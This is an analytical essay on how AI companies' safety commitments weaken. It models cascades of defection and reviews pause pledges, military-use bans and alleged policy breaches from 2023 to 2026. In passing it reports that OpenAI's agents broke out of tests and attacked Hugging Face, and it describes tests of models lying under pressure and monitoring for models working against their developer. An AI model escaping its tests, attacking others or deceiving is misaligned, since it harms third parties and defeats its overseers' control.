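Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became important in late 2026. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is speeding up research so much that capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would and further acceleration is likely. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, for example, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The second condition covers a doubling in speed that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed.

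On 10 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as part of the process of selling its shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

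METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

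Meeting the threshold does not by itself mean that the first two scenarios in Appendix A apply. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to individual models, while the November announcement concerned Anthropic's expectations and its overall pace, so the company could reasonably argue that it does not yet have a highly capable model. The first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic's forecast might meet that condition, but Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which models were meant or when they would arrive.

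Each scenario also requires evidence about competitors. For the first, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close to a similar model. For the second, it would need strong evidence that every close competitor had contained the risk. That would be hard to show for OpenAI. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of its tests and attacked the company Hugging Face. If some competitors are close and at least one is careless, neither promise to delay applies.

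Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Its own plans for this stage, which do not depend on competitors, include recording and monitoring all critical AI development inside the company and researching defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had completed one of the planned measures by 6 October, meeting its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

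On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January, and would delay it further if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. He said Anthropic had done this "proactively" and not because of a safety incident (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps resemble what Anthropic would have to do under the first two scenarios, but Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps towards laws he wanted for the whole industry.

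### Whether the clauses spread defection or restraint

Competitor clauses could make a collapse more likely. If ten developers would each drop a promise after one rival did, a single defection would release the other nine at once. In the earlier example of ten developers with varied thresholds, releasing the rest took three defections. Such a clause also gives a company a respectable explanation for weakening a promise it may have wanted to weaken for other reasons. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own, without publishing more about their risks in return.

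The argument for these clauses is that a conditional promise can give rivals a reason to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, a developer whose rival keeps its promise unconditionally gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by defecting. If the rival instead matches whatever the developer does, the developer gets 3 by keeping its promise and only 1 by defecting, so it no longer gains by defecting.

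A conditional safety policy works only if the developer believes its rival would be strict in return, and if the rival notices a defection before the defector has gained much. The second condition is hard for AI companies to meet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers move faster. A competitor that wanted to match Anthropic's precautions would have trouble judging them from what remained.

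If one company's defection releases all the others from their commitments, a company that wants its rivals to be careful has a strong reason to keep its own promise, because breaking it would free them all to retreat. But a company that does not care how careful its rivals are can end the arrangement alone. A rule that tolerated one or two defectors would give each company slightly less reason to comply, but the arrangement could survive one reckless member.

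Amodei's recent writing gives some support to the more hopeful view. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Trent reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours, but agreeing required no sacrifice from them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

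The November delay went further than that. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that good practices spread through competition for staff, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic also spreads the race, since it leads by example while building ever more powerful models.

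Amodei's proposals also suggest roughly how much of Anthropic's restraint depends on others. He recommended a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it called an experiment and may lengthen.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of these periods using a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. He calculated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait maintained throughout would delay it by about two weeks. The delay in training Anthropic's next model would add only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate.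 Even so, Anthropic accepted this much delay without waiting for proof that every competitor was careful, which is more than Appendix A requires of a company with a careless rival close behind.

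## Whose defection counts and who can see it

In the simple threshold model, every defection counts the same, everyone sees it immediately, and nobody reacts until it has happened. The first assumption doesn't hold for Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses, which apply only when a rival has a dangerously capable model. The other two are just as doubtful, and dropping them changes who can start a cascade and when.

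### Unequal influence

Granovetter's example of friends who count double shows how to model unequal influence. Each rival has a weight, and a developer defects once the defecting rivals' weights add up to its threshold.

Suppose an industry has six developers. The leader has a weight of 0.45, the second-largest developer 0.35, and four small firms 0.05 each. All six have a threshold of 0.4.

| Who leaves first | Their combined weight | What the others do |
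|---|---|---|
| All four small firms | 0.20 | Both large developers stay |
| The second-largest developer | 0.35 | All five stay |
| The second-largest developer and one small firm | 0.40 | All four leave |
| The leader | 0.45 | All five leave |

Counting defectors would be misleading here. Two-thirds of the firms are small, and all of them can leave without causing either large developer to leave. If the largest developer leaves, however, all the others follow. The second-largest developer's exit is not quite enough to cause a full collapse, but it is enough if one small firm also leaves, even though that firm could not influence anyone by itself.

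The weights can come from the threshold formula, which assumes that a developer loses the same amount of ground, *d*, to every defector. If these losses differ, each rival's weight is proportional to the ground the developer would lose to it. The largest company need not have the largest weight, because a maker of coding tools may lose more customers to a small firm with a similar tool than to a much larger company in another line of business. Influence can also be one-sided. If small developers follow everything the leader does but the leader hardly notices them, a retreat can spread from the leader to the small developers but not the other way.

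There is some evidence that the leading developers give little weight to what the others do. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarises an expert assessment of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The reviewers found a growing gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek below them. If the top three had been copying the others, the gap should have narrowed. But the gap partly reflects how little the lower group discloses, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than three months later.

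Some competitors never made these commitments. METR's list of twelve companies with published safety policies omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which all release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, so its missing framework is a lapse. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither those nor the White House commitments, so they have no such commitment to defect from. A company can also sign one set and not the other. When xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

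In the threshold formula, companies that never promised belong in the fixed cost, *c*, rather than in the number of defectors. Their progress can explain why a developer later breaks its promise, but their existence cannot, because they were already free of the promise when the others made it. The developer in the earlier example, with a *b* of 10, a *c* of 4 and a *d* of 2, has a threshold of four. If two of these companies catch up with it, and each hurts it as much as a defector would, *c* rises to 8 and the threshold falls to two, even though nobody has defected.

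Developers cannot take back open-weight models once they release them. People who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and keep using it, whatever its developer promises later. Google DeepMind has pointed out that one company's security does less good when others are careless. Open models make that loss permanent, but only for abilities they already have. A developer whose model is well ahead of open models still protects the public by guarding it.

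### Three breaches that outsiders noticed

When a company publishes a weaker policy, all its rivals see the change at once. If it quietly breaks the old policy instead, they may find out months later or never. In the earlier example of ten developers, three defections started a chain. If those three were quiet breaches, and rivals had an independent 50% chance of learning about each, they would have a one-in-eight chance of learning about all three. But if they had noticed none of them and a journalist then exposed all three, the number of defections they knew about would go from zero to three in a day.

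In 2025 and 2026, watchdog groups accused three leading developers of breaking their own policies. The accusation against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the simplest. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, required a model to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK before release. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

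Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. xAI argued that the result did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. But the framework's condition had no exception for coding models or weaker ones, and the card did not mention the condition.

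Both numbers were public, but seeing the breach required comparing them. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, did so, and The Information reported the breach about a month after the release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, said that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

Later models scored close to the limit. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, reports a score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives Grok 4 Fast a rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so whether the model met the limit depended on that setting. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still included the limit at the end of December, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June,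 does not. The new version requires xAI to judge a model's risks acceptable before releasing it, but no longer includes a MASK score that an outsider could check.

The dispute about OpenAI was over wording. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, because it could not rule out that this one could automate serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards required at that level. For large-scale use inside the company, they include protection against misalignment, in this case the danger that a model works against its own developer.

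OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring was not adequate for the formal safeguards report, because it did not run in real time and so could not prevent harm. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It also said it had no robust test of that ability and relied on substitutes.

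The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments and thereby violating SB 53, a California law that since January had required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because neither its substitute tests nor its experts had found long-range autonomy in the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the rule was ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

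OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, and a separate table calls for a misalignment report when a model combines such autonomy with a High capability. But the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI also decided the question in its own favour, in a document it published with the model. A rival could reasonably count this as a full defection, a partial one or none. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

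In Google's case, the question was whether the company had tested a new model in time. On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a second enquiry, Google added that it had run further tests and that these supported the release.

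Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with a safety document that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 19 February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The company found that the model had reached none of the capability levels that the company's framework defines as critical, although its cybersecurity skills, like Gemini 3 Pro's, had passed an early-warning threshold.

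Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that for seven days Google had cited tests of the previous model. This is plausible, but it comes from the group that made the accusation, and the card gives no dates for the tests. Google may have finished them before 12 February and published them late, in which case it tested the model but failed to disclose the tests on time.

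Safety documents had been late before. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks after launch. The more often leading companies publish late, the less likely their rivals are to treat another delay as a defection.

### Disclosure and conduct

All three companies supplied the evidence against themselves, and they would have been harder to catch if they had published less. xAI published the failing score, OpenAI described the gap in its monitoring, and Google advertised the jump in performance.

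Wang and colleagues' study of the White House promises, in which companies scored 53% on average, depends on disclosure in the same way. A company earned a point on an indicator only if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers read the companies' reports, policies and technical papers, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that companies would control their own scores.

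The results for individual promises show how much such a score can differ from a company's conduct. Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on making AI-generated audio and images recognisable. But half of them made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks, while the other eight averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest, averaging 17%, on protecting model weights, a subject they have reason to keep quiet about. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

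Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps when their other behaviour went against the spirit of the promise. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had an average score of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may be more careful, but they are also large companies with the staff to document what they do, and the forum publishes reports partly meant to help them meet such commitments. A developer that judged its rivals by these scores would probably overestimate defection among companies that say little and underestimate it among those that write well about safety.

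### Hidden doubts

A company can also keep a promise while hiding its opinion of that promise. The economist Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses this kind of concealment to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Many citizens disliked their governments but supported them in public, because opposition was dangerous as long as few others joined it. They did not know how many people shared their opinion. Discontent could therefore grow for years without visible signs, until a small event brought some people into the streets, which made it safer for others to follow.

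The same could happen to a safety commitment. Suppose seven of ten developers find a promise slightly less worthwhile every year, so each one's threshold falls by one. The other three would never defect.

| Year | Thresholds of the seven developers | Defectors by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |

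Support for the promise fell by the same amount every year, and by the fourth year it was low enough that one developer was willing to defect first. Someone who counted only defections would see three years of perfect compliance and then a collapse.

Anthropic's disclosures about its old policy partly fit this pattern. Holden Karnofsky described the pressure to find models below the company's thresholds after it had dropped its pause pledge. While the pledge stood, rivals could only guess how strong that pressure was. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think it had led Anthropic to unreasonable judgements.

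Kuran's work also gives a reason to be cautious about such accounts. Once a regime has fallen, people have an incentive to exaggerate how much they had disliked it, which makes its fall look more inevitable than it was. A company that has given up a promise has a similar incentive to say the promise was never workable.

The comparison with dictatorships also fails because citizens who wanted a different government had to oppose the old one openly, while a developer can gain much of what it wants by breaking its promise in private. Private breaches may therefore delay an open collapse, since a company that can comfortably evade a promise has little need to renounce it.

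### Blame for leaving

Visibility discourages defection, because people can blame a company only for what they know about. It also makes the defections that still happen more influential. Suppose a leading developer would lose 5 if its breach became known, which happens with probability *v*. A leader that gains 3 by defecting does so only if *v* is below 0.6. A leader that gains 6 defects even if discovery is certain. Its weight of 0.45 is enough to make rivals with a threshold of 0.4 defect too, but only if they learn of the breach. Raising *v* from 0.5 to 1 would stop the leader that gains 3, but it would double the chance that the leader that gains 6 starts a cascade.

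Better detection, for instance by outside assessors working inside the companies, should thus make defections rarer but each one more dangerous. How much it deters depends on the size of the penalty. The highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. For companies of this size, damage to their reputation probably matters more than the fine.

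Gallagher criticises Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but calls Anthropic's case "the most important, not because it's the worst" but because current laws cannot prevent it. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. The company's more detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from it. Gallagher expects the rest of the industry to follow if the most safety-conscious developer treats the law this way.

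Anthropic probably drew this attention because it had promised more than its rivals. Gallagher describes its old policy as the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made, and the company withdrew the pledge openly. The article does not mention the Seoul signatories that never published a framework.

One critical article is poor evidence of how much the February rewrite harmed Anthropic. Other developers could also draw different lessons from such criticism. One that was considering withdrawing a pledge might decide to keep it. Another might conclude that Anthropic's mistake was to promise so much, or to announce the change instead of making it quietly.

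### Acting before others do

A leading developer has a further reason to keep its promise, because its own exit may cause the others to leave. In the basic model, nobody considers how their own exit will affect what others do.

Suppose a developer is pivotal, meaning that all the others would defect if it did. It earns 8 in every period in which everyone keeps the promise. If it defects, it earns 10 once and then 4 in every later period, because the others have defected too. Its discount factor, *δ*, is what one unit in the next period is worth to it now. If *δ* is 0.5, a unit is worth half as much if it comes one period from now, and a quarter as much if it comes two periods from now.

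Keeping the promise for good is worth 8 + 8*δ* + 8*δ*² and so on, or 8/(1 − *δ*). Defecting is worth 10 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 8 and 10 − 6*δ*, so the developer does at least as well by keeping its promise when *δ* is at least 1/3. A developer with only modest patience would therefore stay, because defecting would gain it 2 now but lose it 4 in every later period.

A small firm whose exit would not cause others to leave can earn 10 in every period by defecting, as long as the others stay. It therefore has no reason to keep its promise, however patient it is. Concern for future earnings restrains only the developers that others would follow.

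Slow detection weakens this restraint. If rivals take *n* periods to discover the breach, the developer earns 10 in each of those periods, and it keeps its promise only if *δ*ⁿ is at least 1/3. This means *δ* must be at least 0.76 with a delay of four periods and at least 0.91 with a delay of twelve.

Even a patient company may have a low discount factor if it expects the race to end soon. Suppose a developer values future earnings as highly as present ones, but believes there is a 70% chance in each period that some company will win outright and make later earnings irrelevant. Its discount factor is then 0.3, which is too low for it to keep its promise even if rivals would detect a breach at once.

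Foresight can also start a cascade before anyone has left. Suppose the pivotal developer believes that, with probability *q*, the others will defect in the next period regardless of what it does, and that otherwise they will keep their promises as long as it keeps its own. If they defect, it will join them immediately and earn 4 a period from then on. With a *δ* of 0.5, keeping the promise now is worth 16 − 4*q* and defecting is worth 14, so the developer defects if *q* is above one half.

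A rumour that raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 is then enough to make the developer leave, even though nobody has broken the promise and the payoffs haven't changed. Because the developer is pivotal, the others follow, which makes the rumour true even if it was false at first. More patient developers leave only at a higher *q*, which would have to rise above 0.94 if *δ* were 0.9.

If several developers hear the same rumour and make the same calculation, they may all defect at once, leaving no first defector for an outsider to identify.

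## The record of AI developers from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published enough dated policies to show when each company retreated and what reason it gave. All four made some form of pause pledge and once restricted military use of their models. A ban on military use is also a safety commitment, since the company promises to withhold its models from customers who would pay for them.

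### How the pause pledges weakened

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For example, OpenAI could release a model that was very useful to hackers if safeguards reduced the risk to medium. The rules included no exception based on what rivals did.

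OpenAI (2025) repeated both rules on 7 February 2025, in an update for the Paris summit, and replaced them less than ten weeks later. The new framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and added OpenAI's competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

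OpenAI's revision of its framework was mixed. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a highly capable model once its safeguards were good enough. The new version also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework. In the first, from May 2024, the company planned to pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version added the competitor clause.

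Meta is harder to classify. Its February 2025 framework promised to stop only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This was a retreat from the pause pledge Meta had signed in Seoul, but not from an earlier policy of its own.

Anthropic appears twice in the table below because it added a competitor clause in 2024 and removed its pause pledge in 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the company also gave a reason for the removal unrelated to rivals' conduct: the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

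| Date | Company | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | Its own models would then add little to the risk |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Promises to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Harm that existing tools already allow is not a new risk |
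| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | May make its safeguards depend on whether others adopt them | Some safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without them | Such a release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its pause pledge | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |

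Other developers figure in most of these reasons, but no company named a particular rival whose conduct had prompted the change.

### How the military bans ended

OpenAI moved first. Its usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it removed the general ban but continued to prohibit using its services to develop weapons or harm people.

| Date | Company | Change | Main reason given | Competitors mentioned |
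|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its general ban on military use | Clearer rules, and some national security work fits its mission | None |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected government agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis | Governments can use AI for the public's benefit | None |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors | American security and economic leadership | China |
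| 4 February 2025 | Google | Removes a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Democracies should lead in AI | Unnamed countries |

The companies varied in what they gave up. Anthropic kept its ban on designing or using weapons when it made its first exceptions, while Google removed its pledge on weapons. By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

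### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

Seven reviewers used evidence from before 3 June to grade nine companies on 37 indicators for the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing conditions about competitors. Reviewers wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute also found that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

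Four of the nine companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published no full safety framework. The four companies that retreated received the four highest overall grades, from C+ for Anthropic to D+ for Meta. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge since the previous edition, and the institute urged it to reverse that change, but its overall grade stayed the same. This suggests that a company can retreat openly without losing its lead over its peers on safety.

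The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy as well as assessing companies. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is the company's engagement with safety regulation. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for regulation of AI. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

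This advocacy could affect the grades more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' own documents. Some of the reviewers' comments claim more than those documents support. On the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that companies now plan to release systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe". The competitor clauses permit weaker safeguards in some circumstances, but OpenAI's clause applies only if weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

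### What three explanations predict

The companies may have imitated one another, responded to a common shock or made separate decisions for reasons of their own.

| Explanation | Order | Timing | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Companies with low thresholds move first | Gaps may shorten as pressure builds | What other developers do |
| Common shock | Any order | Several changes soon after the same event | The event |
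| Separate decisions | Each company moves when its own promise starts to bind | No pattern across companies | Its own models, costs or customers |

These predictions rule out less than they appear to. Granovetter warned that a threshold model can fit any order of defection unless the thresholds are known from other evidence. The gaps between defections also do not have to shorten in a cascade. In the earlier example of ten developers, one defected in each round, so the gaps were equal. Gaps shorten only if several developers have similar thresholds, or if companies decide faster when more of their rivals have defected.

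A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence, because it has an interest in giving respectable ones. Blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise has become expensive, while a company that did copy a rival might prefer not to say so.

### The reflection problem

Even with many more companies, timing alone could not show whether companies influenced one another or responded to shared causes. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who did not understand mirrors could not tell, from watching a person and their reflection move together, which one caused the other to move. Similarly, a company's behaviour matches the average behaviour of its group whether the group influences the company or the same pressures act on all of them.

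A simple formula shows the difficulty. Let *s* be the direct pressure on a company to weaken its policy, *m* the average amount by which its rivals have weakened theirs, and *i* the strength of their influence. The company then weakens its policy by *s* + *im*. If all the companies are alike, each weakens its policy by the average amount, so *m* = *s*/(1 − *i*).

Suppose each company weakens its policy by 10. This could happen because the direct pressure is 10 and the companies ignore one another, or because the direct pressure is only 5 and *i* is one half, since 5/(1 − 0.5) is also 10. Someone who saw only the policies could not tell these cases apart, although influence accounts for none of the weakening in the first and half of it in the second.

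A pressure that falls on only one company is much more informative. Suppose one of four companies comes under a direct pressure of 7. Without influence, it weakens its policy by 7 and the others leave theirs unchanged. If *i* is one half, it weakens its policy by 8 and each of the others weakens its own by 2, because the companies respond to one another. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, both in 2026, came close to this kind of test.

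### Testing the pause pledges

The gaps between the five changes to pause pledges were 111 days, 1 day, 70 days and 315 days. They did not shorten over time, and the longest came last. The order of the changes is not clear evidence that developers imitated each other either. Anthropic was the first to add a competitor clause and the last to make a change, so whether it led or followed the others depends on which change counts as its defection.

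Meta and Google DeepMind published their frameworks a day apart. If four companies each chose a random day in a period of 500 days, the chance that any two would land within a day of each other is about 3.5%. A shared deadline probably explains the timing, since both companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind could hardly have drafted its policy in response to Meta's, which was published only the day before.

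OpenAI's update for the summit came three days later and did not weaken its pledges. If the change of government in Washington that January had pushed all the developers to weaken theirs, OpenAI would have had reason to do so in that update, but it waited until April.

In explaining the April revision, OpenAI wrote that its own models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In July 2025, it treated a model as highly capable in biology for the first time. Anthropic removed its pledge two weeks after acknowledging how difficult it had become to show that its newest model was below a threshold. Both companies therefore rewrote their rules when the old ones were about to become burdensome, as the separate-decisions explanation predicts.

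Footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework are direct evidence that the companies read one another's policies. In them, OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its own reports on capabilities and safeguards. It also acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI.

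OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic added a similar one. OpenAI may well have borrowed the idea, but that is different from retreating under competitive pressure, because Anthropic had not used its clause to lower any safeguards and so had not taken any business from OpenAI by doing so.

### Testing the military bans

The changes to military policy look more like a cascade, because the gaps between them got shorter, from about five and a half months to a little over four and then to three. But three gaps of different lengths will be in decreasing order one time in six by chance, so the pattern is only slight evidence of imitation.

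The pattern also depends on which of Anthropic's decisions counts. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir to supply its models to US intelligence and defence agencies. If this, rather than the June exceptions, was its real change of course, the gaps become almost ten months, three days and three months, and the pattern disappears.

Dating the shift to late 2024 would favour a common shock as the explanation. On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make more use of advanced AI. Meta opened its models to those agencies on 4 November, Anthropic announced its partnership on 7 November, and OpenAI announced one with the weapons maker Anduril in early December. However, the memorandum came too late to explain OpenAI's change in January 2024 or Anthropic's first exceptions in June.

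All four companies could sell to the same large customer, the military, which makes the explanations hard to separate. A ban on military work costs a company few sales until the military wants to buy, and then it costs every company sales at about the same time. It is also unclear whether a rival's defection would strengthen the incentive to follow. The first company to lift its ban faces the most criticism from staff and the public, which gives others a reason to wait and then follow. But it also has fewer competitors for the contracts, so the commercial reward may shrink as more companies enter.

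### A penalty for a holdout

By early 2026, Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon but still barred it from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused and forfeited the contract. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work.

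In the threshold formula, such a penalty raises one company's fixed cost of keeping a promise, *c*. The developer in the earlier example, with a *b* of 10, a *c* of 4 and a *d* of 2, kept its promise until four rivals had defected. A penalty of 7 would raise its *c* to 11, and it would defect even if every rival kept its promise. Anthropic did not give way, so it must have valued the limits more than avoiding the penalty, or expected the courts to remove it.

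The courts have so far given Anthropic only partial relief. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

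The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that keeps control over how the military uses its models could face the same argument, so the case is also a warning to other holdouts. The threat to the banks that left the climate alliance applied to every American member, whereas here the government punished one company and the others could see what happened to it.

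Within hours of the government penalizing Anthropic in late February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. It is unclear whether these limits are as strict as Anthropic's. If they are, the penalty moved business to OpenAI without weakening the safety commitment. If they are looser in practice, OpenAI gained business by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused.

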